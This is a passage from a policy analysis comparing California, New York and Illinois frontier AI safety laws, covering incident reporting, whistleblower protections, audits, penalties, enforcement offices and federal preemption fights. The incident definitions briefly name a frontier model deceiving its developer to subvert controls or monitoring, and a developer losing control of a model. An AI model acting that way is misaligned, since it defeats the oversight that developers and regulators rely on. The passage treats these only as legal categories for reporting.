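All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as any of four events:

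1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them without authorization, and this "results in death or bodily injury."
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury."
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk."

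The definition is narrower than the name suggests. If a foreign government copied the complete weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft. They also would not require a report if a model escaped the developer's control without injuring anyone, unless it deceived the developer in the way described in item 4 or caused harm that counts under item 2. The laws don't make clear whether harm under item 2 must reach the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

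Only the clause on deception covers near misses, which are what accident investigators most want to hear about. That clause has several conditions, and the developer initially decides whether an episode "demonstrates" an increased risk of catastrophe. The clause would not cover a model that deceived an outside company but not its own developer.

New York's amended act replaces the December text's definition of a reportable incident with California's narrower one. The December text covered known or suspected critical harm and also events that increased the risk of it, including unauthorized access to weights, failures of control and a model acting autonomously, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended act keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline. The change was probably a loss for officials who wanted early warning, since a fast deadline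 is of little use when events hardly ever qualify.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, as they would have under S.B. 1047. In New York, they start at that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the report goes to the appropriate police or safety agency.

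The incident report is short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a plain description. In California and New York, developers and members of the public also state whether the incident involved internal use, and Illinois's reporting system includes the same question. Under S.B. 53, California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law, although A&O Shearman describes them as appearing on the developer's website. New York and Illinois also keep their reports confidential. Each state must publish a yearly summary without names, starting from 1 January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

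Officials can pass incident reports to other governments, including the federal government. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

All three laws also allow for developers to meet state requirements by following a federal standard. California and New York may designate a federal standard at least roughly as strict as their own incident-reporting rules, and a developer that follows it satisfies those rules, though New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois lets a developer satisfy the entire act this way, provided that the federal standard also requires equivalent outside audits. Developers would then have one set of rules to follow, and each state could still penalize a company that broke them.

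### Whistleblowers and auditors

Incident reports and frameworks both come from the developer's management. A state can also learn what happens inside the company from employees and auditors, and the three laws differ most on these two sources.

California bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Reports of such a danger are protected even if no law has been broken, as the California Report had suggested.

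Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and show the complaints to officers and directors every quarter, withholding each complaint from any officer or director accused in it. In court, an employee must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence," a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees, and a judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

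The main weakness of California's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois copies this definition and much of the rest, but also amends its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine counts the internal reporting duties among the Illinois law's distinctive features, although California's are nearly identical. New York's act has no whistleblower section. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, publicized a portal for tech workers in September 2026, but the portal itself doesn't protect users from being fired.

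The main new requirement in Illinois is an outside audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety and to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents only on its premises or to take no notes.

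The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has materially departed from the law and why, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to one section of the law, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. The audit does not cover the separate section on incident reports. An auditor could find that a company ran every test it had promised without having to judge whether those were the right tests or whether the model is safe. State officials can ask for access to the auditor's report but are entitled only to a redacted version,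 so the auditor sees more than the government does.

Even so, the Illinois audit has someone outside the company check whether it has kept its commitments, which the California and New York laws do not require. The closest they come is requiring a developer to describe its use of outside parties in its framework and disclose their involvement in its transparency report. A developer could apparently meet the disclosure requirement by truthfully stating that no outside parties were involved.

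### Penalties

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York and Illinois allow the same amount for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and can do so when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. In Illinois, failing to have an audit done is also grounds for a suit. Whistleblowers in California can sue separately over retaliation.

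For the smallest company that could be liable, with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. S.B. 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $20 million for a model that cost $200 million to train. None of the three statutes explains how to count violations, so the total could grow if a court counted each missed test or misleading statement separately. If a company were found to have lied about catastrophic risk, the reaction of customers and investors might also hurt it far more than the fine.

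The penalty sections name only large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have to report incidents, publish basic transparency reports and avoid false statements about risk. A smaller company that ignored those duties would break the law without facing a civil penalty under it. The drafters may have wanted to spare start-ups, or expected other laws to cover them, since all three acts leave existing legal duties in place.

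### Who enforces the laws

California splits responsibility for S.B. 53 among existing agencies. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports, the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, and the attorney general sues developers that violate it. The law does not give the Office of Emergency Services general power to write rules for developers. Illinois gives its emergency management agency a similar role, but the attorney general also reviews incident reports, and the agency can charge developers fees.

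New York has gone further by creating the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay its costs. DIGIT can write regulations to implement the act and can consider requiring more reporting and publication, including information about what happened after an incident. It could therefore fix some weaknesses in New York's feedback without new legislation, though its express power to add requirements covers information, not the safety of the models themselves.

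Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). On 17 November James announced her own unit, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it and was still hiring staff.

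Also on 10 November, Hochul's office announced a state center that will test frontier models independently, conduct research and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The RAISE Act relies on what companies report about their own systems and doesn't require them to submit models for testing. If developers give the center access, it could provide evidence about the models that New York's other arrangements don't.

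None of the three laws expressly lets officials order a developer to stop training a model, withdraw one or add a safeguard. Officials can read a report, pass it on and ask a court to fine a developer that has broken one of its duties. Hochul has said New York could look into requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch." According to *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026), a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models, and potentially limit the computing power they use.

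## The case for leaving frontier AI rules to the states

Few defenders of state AI laws want the federal government to stay out altogether. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier bills, said in February 2026 that S.B. 53 would make a "good national standard," though not the only one, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). He called it "absurd" for Congress to do nothing about AI and also forbid the states to act. California Attorney General Rob Bonta asked congressional leaders to make any federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, 2025). In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, including Oklahoma's, asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing, a role for state officials in enforcing the federal rules, and a ban on preemption, according to the Illinois Attorney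 General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). These officials are defending the states' power to make and enforce their own rules, whether or not Congress also acts.

EPIC objects to preemption by executive action. Its president, Alan Butler, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws," Broadband Breakfast reports. Even if he is right, Congress could still preempt state law by statute, so the case for the states needs reasons why Congress shouldn't.

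Some Republicans also favor leaving frontier AI rules to the states. Nearly all Republican senators sided with the states in the 99 to 1 vote that removed the moratorium. Lawmakers in Republican-governed Utah have introduced a bill resembling California's S.B. 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) observe in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* that governors of both parties want to regulate AI. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed preemption in late 2025, though his own proposals dealt mainly with children, privacy and data centers rather than catastrophic risk.

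### Congress has not acted

Congress has passed no general law for private AI developers, and Wiener thinks its record on other technology gives little reason to wait for one. He pointed out that Congress has also failed to pass a federal privacy law, net neutrality rules or protections for minors on social media. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, similarly argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that Congress has failed to regulate technology for a generation, with only narrow, reactive exceptions. Matt Calkins, who heads the software company Appian, told The Hill in *‘We have no peers’* that a year earlier he would have left the matter to Washington, but "the federal government is not taking the lead."

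An essay in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that federal silence cannot invite or permit the states to regulate AI, because AI is a matter of national economic and political stability, which belongs to the federal government alone. Silence would amount to a decision if Congress had weighed frontier rules and concluded that the country was better off without them, and a state law would then frustrate that choice. But Congress considered barring state AI laws twice in 2025 and declined both times, which is hard to read as a decision that nobody should regulate. It is for the courts to decide whether the Constitution reserves the subject to Congress anyway.

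This argument holds only until Congress passes an adequate law. It is weaker in December 2026 than it was in February, because Obernolte and Trahan now have a bill before the House.

The sponsors of the three state laws have the most reason to praise them, but they also doubt that those laws will be enough or that any legislature can keep up with AI. In September 2026 Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on the frontier laboratories to negotiate an agreement with one another to pace development, with outside verification. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener and two Illinois legislators signed with them. They wrote that AI's advance would probably outrun "the current speed of government action," and that coordinated pacing was likely the only thing that could prevent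 a catastrophe. They added that pacing wouldn't replace action by states, Congress or other countries.

### Protecting residents

States have long regulated threats to public safety. Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* cites household chemicals, building codes and the electrical grid as areas where state governments wrote the first standards, and describes states as the primary regulators of public health. Bonta likewise invoked states' duty to protect their residents' "health, safety, and welfare."

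State building codes are easy to justify because a building stands in one state and its collapse mainly harms people there. A pathogen designed with a model's help would cross state lines within days. Every state has an interest in preventing that, but none has a better claim than its neighbors to set the rule for the model. The tradition of state safety regulation therefore supports a state's right to act more than it supports leaving frontier AI rules to the states. It fits best where the harm is local, as with a chatbot that endangers a child.

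As evidence that regulation does no great damage, Bonta also cited California, which has a comprehensive privacy law and is home to 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies. But he wrote in November 2025, before S.B. 53 took effect, and most of those companies grew without any frontier law. Their success suggests that California's earlier technology laws were tolerable, but it doesn't show how much a release ban would have harmed them.

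### One state, one national company

A frontier developer trains the same models for customers in every state, with one set of tests, one security team and usually one safety framework. When California requires the company to publish and follow that framework, customers in Ohio can read it too, and they get whatever protection it provides. Wiener relies on this public access when he says that the public and outside experts do the grading, "and the world will know," in response to critics who complain that companies grade their own homework under S.B. 53.

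Opponents agree that California's rules can shape AI development nationwide, and they object to that. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* calls this the "California effect," in which the state's market is so large that companies build to its rules everywhere. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy." This raises a real problem of consent, since people in Ohio cannot vote out a California legislator.

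How much a state law affects people in other states depends on what it requires. A Texan loses very little when California makes a company publish a document, and Weinberg calls the compliance costs "a rounding error" for companies this rich. S.B. 1047's release ban, by contrast, could have let one state's courts keep a product from the whole country. The more effectively a state law controls a developer, the more it also governs people who never elected that state's legislature.

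State laws also benefit other states unevenly. A published framework helps people in every state, but New York's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk go to its officials in confidence, so other states benefit only if New York shares the summaries or acts on them. Courts may also limit how far a state can regulate conduct beyond its borders.

### When federal policy swings

Preemption would let only the federal government set the rules, and an election could change them. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, a state senator warned of a precedent in which "whatever party has Federal power makes all the rules."

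Federal policy on frontier AI has changed repeatedly. CSIS traces it from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety to the Trump administration's deregulation, and then to the spring of 2026. That spring, Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the White House briefly considered a form of government review before release. It settled on a voluntary program, then imposed export controls days later. Three states' laws now use the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

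State law can also change direction. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law, aimed mostly at discrimination by automated systems rather than at frontier risk. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast. Federal pressure and a lawsuit may have been enough to weaken the law without preemption.

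State frontier AI rules are better protected against repeal than Colorado's AI law was, because three states have similar ones. If California repealed S.B. 53, New York and Illinois would still require developers to publish a framework once their own duties took effect, whereas a single federal statute would have no such backup.

### Experiments, or copies of what companies already did

Bonta used the old description of states as "laboratories of democracy," but the path from S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53 is a weaker example of this than it first appears. Wiener described it as trying one approach, losing to a veto and trying another. Because S.B. 1047 never took effect, nobody learned from it whether a release ban prevents harm or drives companies away.

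New York is a clearer example. Its legislature passed a bar on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Hochul negotiated it away in December 2025. California's S.B. 53 had not yet taken effect, so evidence that it worked can't have been New York's reason for copying it. Two months later, Wiener himself thought it was too soon to judge the law. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that Hochul gave no public explanation and suspect that California's text seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Hochul did praise the result as a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states, in a press release that LexBlog quotes, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because it reduced the patchwork of state rules.

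The CSIS comparison supports both readings of this history. It describes the states as test beds and finds that they learned from one another's bills. It also suggests a "lock-in effect," in which S.B. 53 became the benchmark and the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved toward it, losing their most controversial provisions. The remaining provisions were close to existing industry practice, which outside graders rate poorly. CSIS cites SaferAI, which rates companies' published safety frameworks and gave its best-scoring company 34 percent. It also cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Legislators who write such practice into law can stop companies from backsliding, but they start from a low standard.

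State laws do differ in some ways. Illinois kept the audits that California and New York had dropped. Virginia and Connecticut have enacted a different model, built on independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that assess developers. Obernolte and Trahan borrowed that model for their June draft, and took some of the draft's transparency provisions almost word for word from S.B. 53, as Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something*. So the states found wording that legislators, governors and companies could all accept, and Congress can use it. This is useful knowledge about politics and drafting, but knowledge about safety will have to wait at least until Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

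Even then, states will be poor laboratories for frontier AI rules, because the national reach that makes their laws attractive also makes the effects hard to measure. A state that raises its minimum wage can compare its results with those of a neighboring state. But when Illinois requires a developer to hire an auditor, customers in Indiana are served by the same audited company, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could still compare a company before and after the audits, or large developers with those below the revenue threshold, but both comparisons are weaker.

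### Can a state office judge a frontier lab?

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that state governments can regulate frontier AI well. He thinks AI may require serious regulation within ten years and possibly within two. He believes only the federal government has the expertise, money and constitutional position to carry out complex national security work. He thinks it should start building the necessary skills now because that will take more than a few months.

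Bullock's main example is Illinois, whose law requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to define those standards for frontier AI. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient, until only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit deters companies from hiring one that will approve anything. He thinks Illinois drafted the provision well, but that even at its best the state has a small fraction of the federal government's capacity for this kind of work. Under the June draft, federal officials could license auditors, revoke their licenses and set minimum requirements for an audit.

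He sees a similar gap in California. He writes that xAI complies with S.B. 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in brief and general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Wiener's public graders can call that framework bad, but xAI can ignore them.

DIGIT, the rule-writing office that developers fund within New York's financial regulator, is part of the state's answer. The attorney general's new unit will provide technical expertise for investigations, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The planned testing center might also let the state examine models itself. Bullock concedes that New York's rulemaking power could in theory strengthen its transparency duties, but he doubts that a state financial regulator can oversee California software companies as rigorously as the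 Commerce Department could.

So far the staffing supports his view. DIGIT's first full-time hire is a compliance lawyer. New York may still hire people who can spot what is missing from a test of a model's biological knowledge, but they will be scarce and expensive. In a survey of state technology officials that StateScoop cites, 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The survey concerned AI across state government, not frontier oversight, so it shows only that New York has few candidates to recruit from. California is trying to move some of the work outside government. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system for independent safety audits.

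How much expertise a state needs depends on what officials must decide under its law. Anyone can check online that a framework exists. To find out whether a company ran a test it had promised, an attorney general needs the company's records and someone who can understand them, such as an expert witness hired as in any technical lawsuit. Deciding whether it was the right test requires people about as skilled as the company's own staff and, for weapons risks, may also require classified information. An opinion piece on Fox News argues that preventing the worst risks requires classified systems that only the federal government has. The three state laws let developers choose their own tests, so officials mostly don't have to decide whether a test was the right one. Offices with modest expertise can therefore enforce these laws, but a state that revived S.B. 1047's release ban would face Bullock's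 objection.

Even under the present laws, officials will have to interpret some documents alone. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither California nor New York has set out how to analyze incident reports or summaries of internal-use risk, or what to do with them afterwards. Both kinds of document are confidential, so the journalists and researchers who grade published frameworks can't help. Narayan proposes a platform for sharing reports among states. Several small offices could then read the same document, which would help if at least one of them employs someone who understands it.

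A weakness in Bullock's comparison is that he sets existing state offices against a federal agency as it might become. The June draft would authorize $100 million a year to turn CAISI into something closer to a regulator. He admits that this depends on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, although its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. The federal government also had far more capacity than California or New York but had not organized it. Bullock describes the June 2026 export controls as a scramble by a government that was apparently caught by surprise, using powers that Congress had never designed for AI.

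Bullock opposes the June draft's broad three-year preemption. He argues that states have found it much easier than Congress has to pass frontier laws, so blocking state laws could leave the country stuck with the rules of 2026 while models keep improving.

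## The case for clearing away state rules, and the attempts to do it

Bullock would have Congress create a federal regulator while the states keep their powers. The White House, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, want to remove state laws sooner and replace them with much less regulation. For part of 2025, Cruz was willing to suspend state rules without a national standard to replace them.

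### One model for fifty states

In September 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing whose title presented the choice as a nationwide AI strategy or "Californication." One witness, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, gave the most careful version of the case against state rules. *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025) argues that a laboratory cannot train a separate model for each state, because a training run can last several months and takes an enormous amount of data and computing power. If one state's law changes how a company trains its model, customers in the other forty-nine states therefore get the changed model too.

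Frazier contrasts this with a California law, upheld by the Supreme Court in 2023, that banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions. He says the law didn't force out-of-state producers to change their whole process, and didn't change the meat, because "a pig is a pig." But a model trained to satisfy one state's mandates, he argues, is a different product. If a state ordered developers to remove virology papers from their training data, a vaccine researcher in another state would have to work with a model that was weaker in virology.

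Frazier finds precedents in early American history for the consent problem raised by the California effect. He writes that under the Articles of Confederation, New York charged fees to every vessel passing through its waters, and its neighbors resented it. Virginia had about a fifth of the country's people at the founding, but this gave it no more right than Delaware to steer national affairs. In his view, California's huge economy gives it no such right today.

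This objection holds even if the state law is a good one, so it is stronger than a complaint about cost. But it applies only to a law that changes the model or keeps it off the market. Such a law was pending when Frazier testified, because the RAISE Act still contained the bar on risky releases that New York's legislature had passed in June. None of the three current laws specifies what a developer must train on or when it must hold a model back. New York and Illinois will soon forbid large developers to train frontier models without registering, but a company can register by filing a form and paying a fee. Frazier's objection therefore applies mostly to laws that states may pass next.

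The argument that companies will build to the strictest state's rules everywhere is also in tension with the more common complaint about a patchwork, because those companies would be following one set of rules. Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), says that state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes." Both complaints can be right only where state requirements contradict each other or accumulate, and the three frontier laws mostly repeat one another. A contradiction would arise if, for example, one state required developers to keep users' conversations for investigators and another required them to delete the same conversations.

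Frazier's other argument is about national security. He says AI has made biological weapons easier to create and defenses have not kept up, so the regulation of frontier models belongs "squarely and exclusively" to the national government. Pathogens are surely a national problem, but he doesn't explain how a duty to publish a safety framework would interfere with biodefense. The threat gives Congress a good reason to act, but that alone doesn't mean California should stop regulating frontier models.

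He proposes that the federal government regulate how models are developed and that states regulate how they are used, for example by policing deceptive practices, setting standards for what their own agencies buy, and requiring disclosure in particular settings. He also wants state laws to have expiry dates and frequent independent reviews. This division makes sense for hiring software or medical chatbots, where a state can regulate the employer or the clinic. It works badly for catastrophic risk. Someone who wants a model's help with a nerve agent won't obey a state's rules on responsible use, and by then the developer has already decided what the model will refuse. Limiting states to regulating use would therefore leave the worst harms to Congress, which has passed no law about them.

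### Start-ups and China

Trump's order says that differing state rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups." As in other industries, reading a statute takes about as much work for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand, so the burden per employee is greater for small companies. This is a good argument against a law like Colorado's original AI act, which reached ordinary businesses that used automated systems to make decisions about people.

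This argument is weak against the frontier laws. The computing threshold excludes nearly all start-ups, and the revenue test exempts smaller frontier developers from the framework and audit requirements. Start-ups are most likely to be covered because of the loose wording about companies that modify another developer's frontier model, which a legislature could fix in a sentence.

Sacks adds that some large companies like it this way. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture," meaning that it stirred up fear to get states to pass rules that burden its smaller rivals. Anthropic did support California's laws, but a company trying to cripple small rivals would be unlikely to choose laws that exempt them from nearly everything. It is at least as plausible that Anthropic supported the laws because it already published a framework and would have little to change.

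The argument about competition with China has the widest appeal in Congress. In a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, lawmakers warn of ceding "global AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party." Cruz often compares AI with the early internet, which he says flourished because Washington kept its rules light in the 1990s. The argument works only if state laws slow American developers enough to matter in the race, and its supporters seldom say how large the delay would be. A ban on release could clearly slow them that much, but it is hard to see how requiring a document that the leading companies were already writing could delay them by months. The clearest case so far of an American government interrupting a frontier model is federal: the Commerce Department used export controls against Mythos and Fable in June 2026.

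The lawmakers also say in their letter that generally applicable laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. That is true of fraud and defective products. But these laws mostly operate after someone has been hurt, and they don't require developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks.

The case for preemption is strong against state laws that would force changes to a model or block it, but much weaker against the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Supporters of preemption have still tried to remove both kinds at once.

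### The moratorium

The first attempt came in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. The House passed the bill on 22 May, 215 to 214. The moratorium covered laws that impose design, documentation or liability requirements on AI in particular, but exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology and laws that make AI easier to deploy. S.B. 53 would have been unenforceable had it existed then, because its duty to write and publish a safety framework is a documentation requirement.

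Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. Under this procedure, senators can strike provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. A ban on enforcing state laws was vulnerable because, on its own, it involved no spending.

Cruz solved this by turning the ban into a funding condition. To receive certain funds from the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a state would have to agree not to enforce its AI laws. After further negotiation, the condition applied to a new $500 million, although Democrats on Cruz's committee argued that the wording still put states' older broadband money at risk. In Leveson's terms, the Senate version replaced the House's command to the states with an offer that a rich state could turn down. California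 might have kept its AI laws and forgone the money. Poor rural states would have found that harder, but they were not the ones writing frontier laws.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the senator Cruz most needed to win over. Her state is home to the country music business and had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise. The moratorium would last five years, and states could keep enforcing laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Almost any rule protecting children who use chatbots places some burden on AI, so a company could have argued in court that the burden was undue. Child-safety groups objected loudly to this condition, and Blackburn abandoned the deal a day after announcing it. She said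 Congress should pass its own protections for children and for privacy before blocking the states'.

Early on 1 July, during an all-night session of votes on amendments, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to strike his own provision.

### Why 99 to 1

The measure ended with only one vote in the Senate, even though it had passed the House and the White House and much of the industry wanted it. The margin is misleading, because the outcome was no longer in doubt by the time senators voted.

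Republicans held 53 seats and could expect no Democratic votes, so four defections would defeat the moratorium. Blackburn had already defected, and others, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, had opposed it all along. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it, as had 40 attorneys general from both parties. Once Cruz could no longer win, a senator would have gained nothing by voting for the moratorium and would have given an opponent material for a campaign advertisement about children and chatbots. Party leaders also did not want to lose the tax bill over AI. It passed the Senate later that day 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

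The vote is therefore weak evidence that Republican senators like state AI regulation, and even weaker evidence that they like laws such as S.B. 53. It is better evidence about this particular bargain, which would have required parents' groups, musicians, governors and conservatives who distrust large technology companies to give up the protection they had without getting any federal protection in return. Each group wanted to save a different state law, so each exemption Cruz offered to one group reminded the others of what they were losing. Few of these people were thinking about catastrophic risk. Frontier safety laws survived the summer of 2025 largely because the same moratorium would have blocked laws on deepfakes and children.

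### The Action Plan and the defense bill

The White House tried a softer version three weeks later. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told agencies that award AI-related funding to consider a state's regulatory climate, but also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet networks, to "evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere" with its work under the Communications Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. The plan didn't set a penalty or say which laws were imprudent, so states had little to react to. Newsom signed S.B. 53 two months later.

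In November, Republican leaders in the House tried to add preemption to another bill, the annual defense authorization. Congress passes that bill every year, and members who dislike one provision seldom vote against the whole, so it often carries measures that can't pass alone. Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard. But the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so the sponsors needed support from Democrats, which they had not needed in the summer. They still had no agreed federal standard to offer the Democrats. By early December, the leaders had given up on including preemption in the bill.

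### The order of 11 December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress, by executive order. Cruz, Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stood with him as he displayed the signed order. A president can't repeal a state law by order, and the text partly reflects this. It says the administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard, and presents its other measures as a check on the most onerous state laws until one exists. Its six operative sections direct federal officials to work on suing states, listing their onerous laws, withholding money from them, considering a federal disclosure standard, explaining when existing federal law displaces state law, and drafting a bill for Congress. All six give a role to the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the post Sacks then held.

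The first of them gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, on the grounds that they regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful. The Justice Department set it up in January 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. On 24 April the department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, arguing that the state's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. Sacks wrote that AI models shouldn't have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI," according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

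The Justice Department's decision to join xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act was an odd test of the order's main theory. The department's complaint didn't mention burdens on other states, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out, and its announcement didn't mention the task force. Colorado replaced the law the following month, before a court had ruled. An equal-protection claim would also be of little use against S.B. 53, which doesn't mention race or sex.

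The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that names the "onerous" ones and refers suitable cases to the task force. The evaluation must at least name laws that make models alter truthful outputs, a description aimed at Colorado, and laws that may compel developers "to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. The second description is the only one in the order that comes close to fitting a frontier transparency law. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, presumed that Colorado's law would be on the list. It is harder to guess whether California's would be, because Commerce would first have to conclude that requiring developers to publish a safety framework is unconstitutional compelled speech.

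Commerce missed the deadline for its list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the list hadn't appeared and that Commerce wouldn't comment. The delay has held up much of the order, because three other parts depend on the list. The task force was supposed to draw targets from it, the broadband condition applies to the states it names, and the FCC's deadline runs from the day the list is published.

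#### Broadband money

The funding section revives Cruz's idea without an act of Congress. By the same date in March, Commerce was to announce that states with onerous AI laws were ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment funds," the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. The administration had cut construction costs, so the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) expected $21 billion of the program's $42.45 billion to remain.

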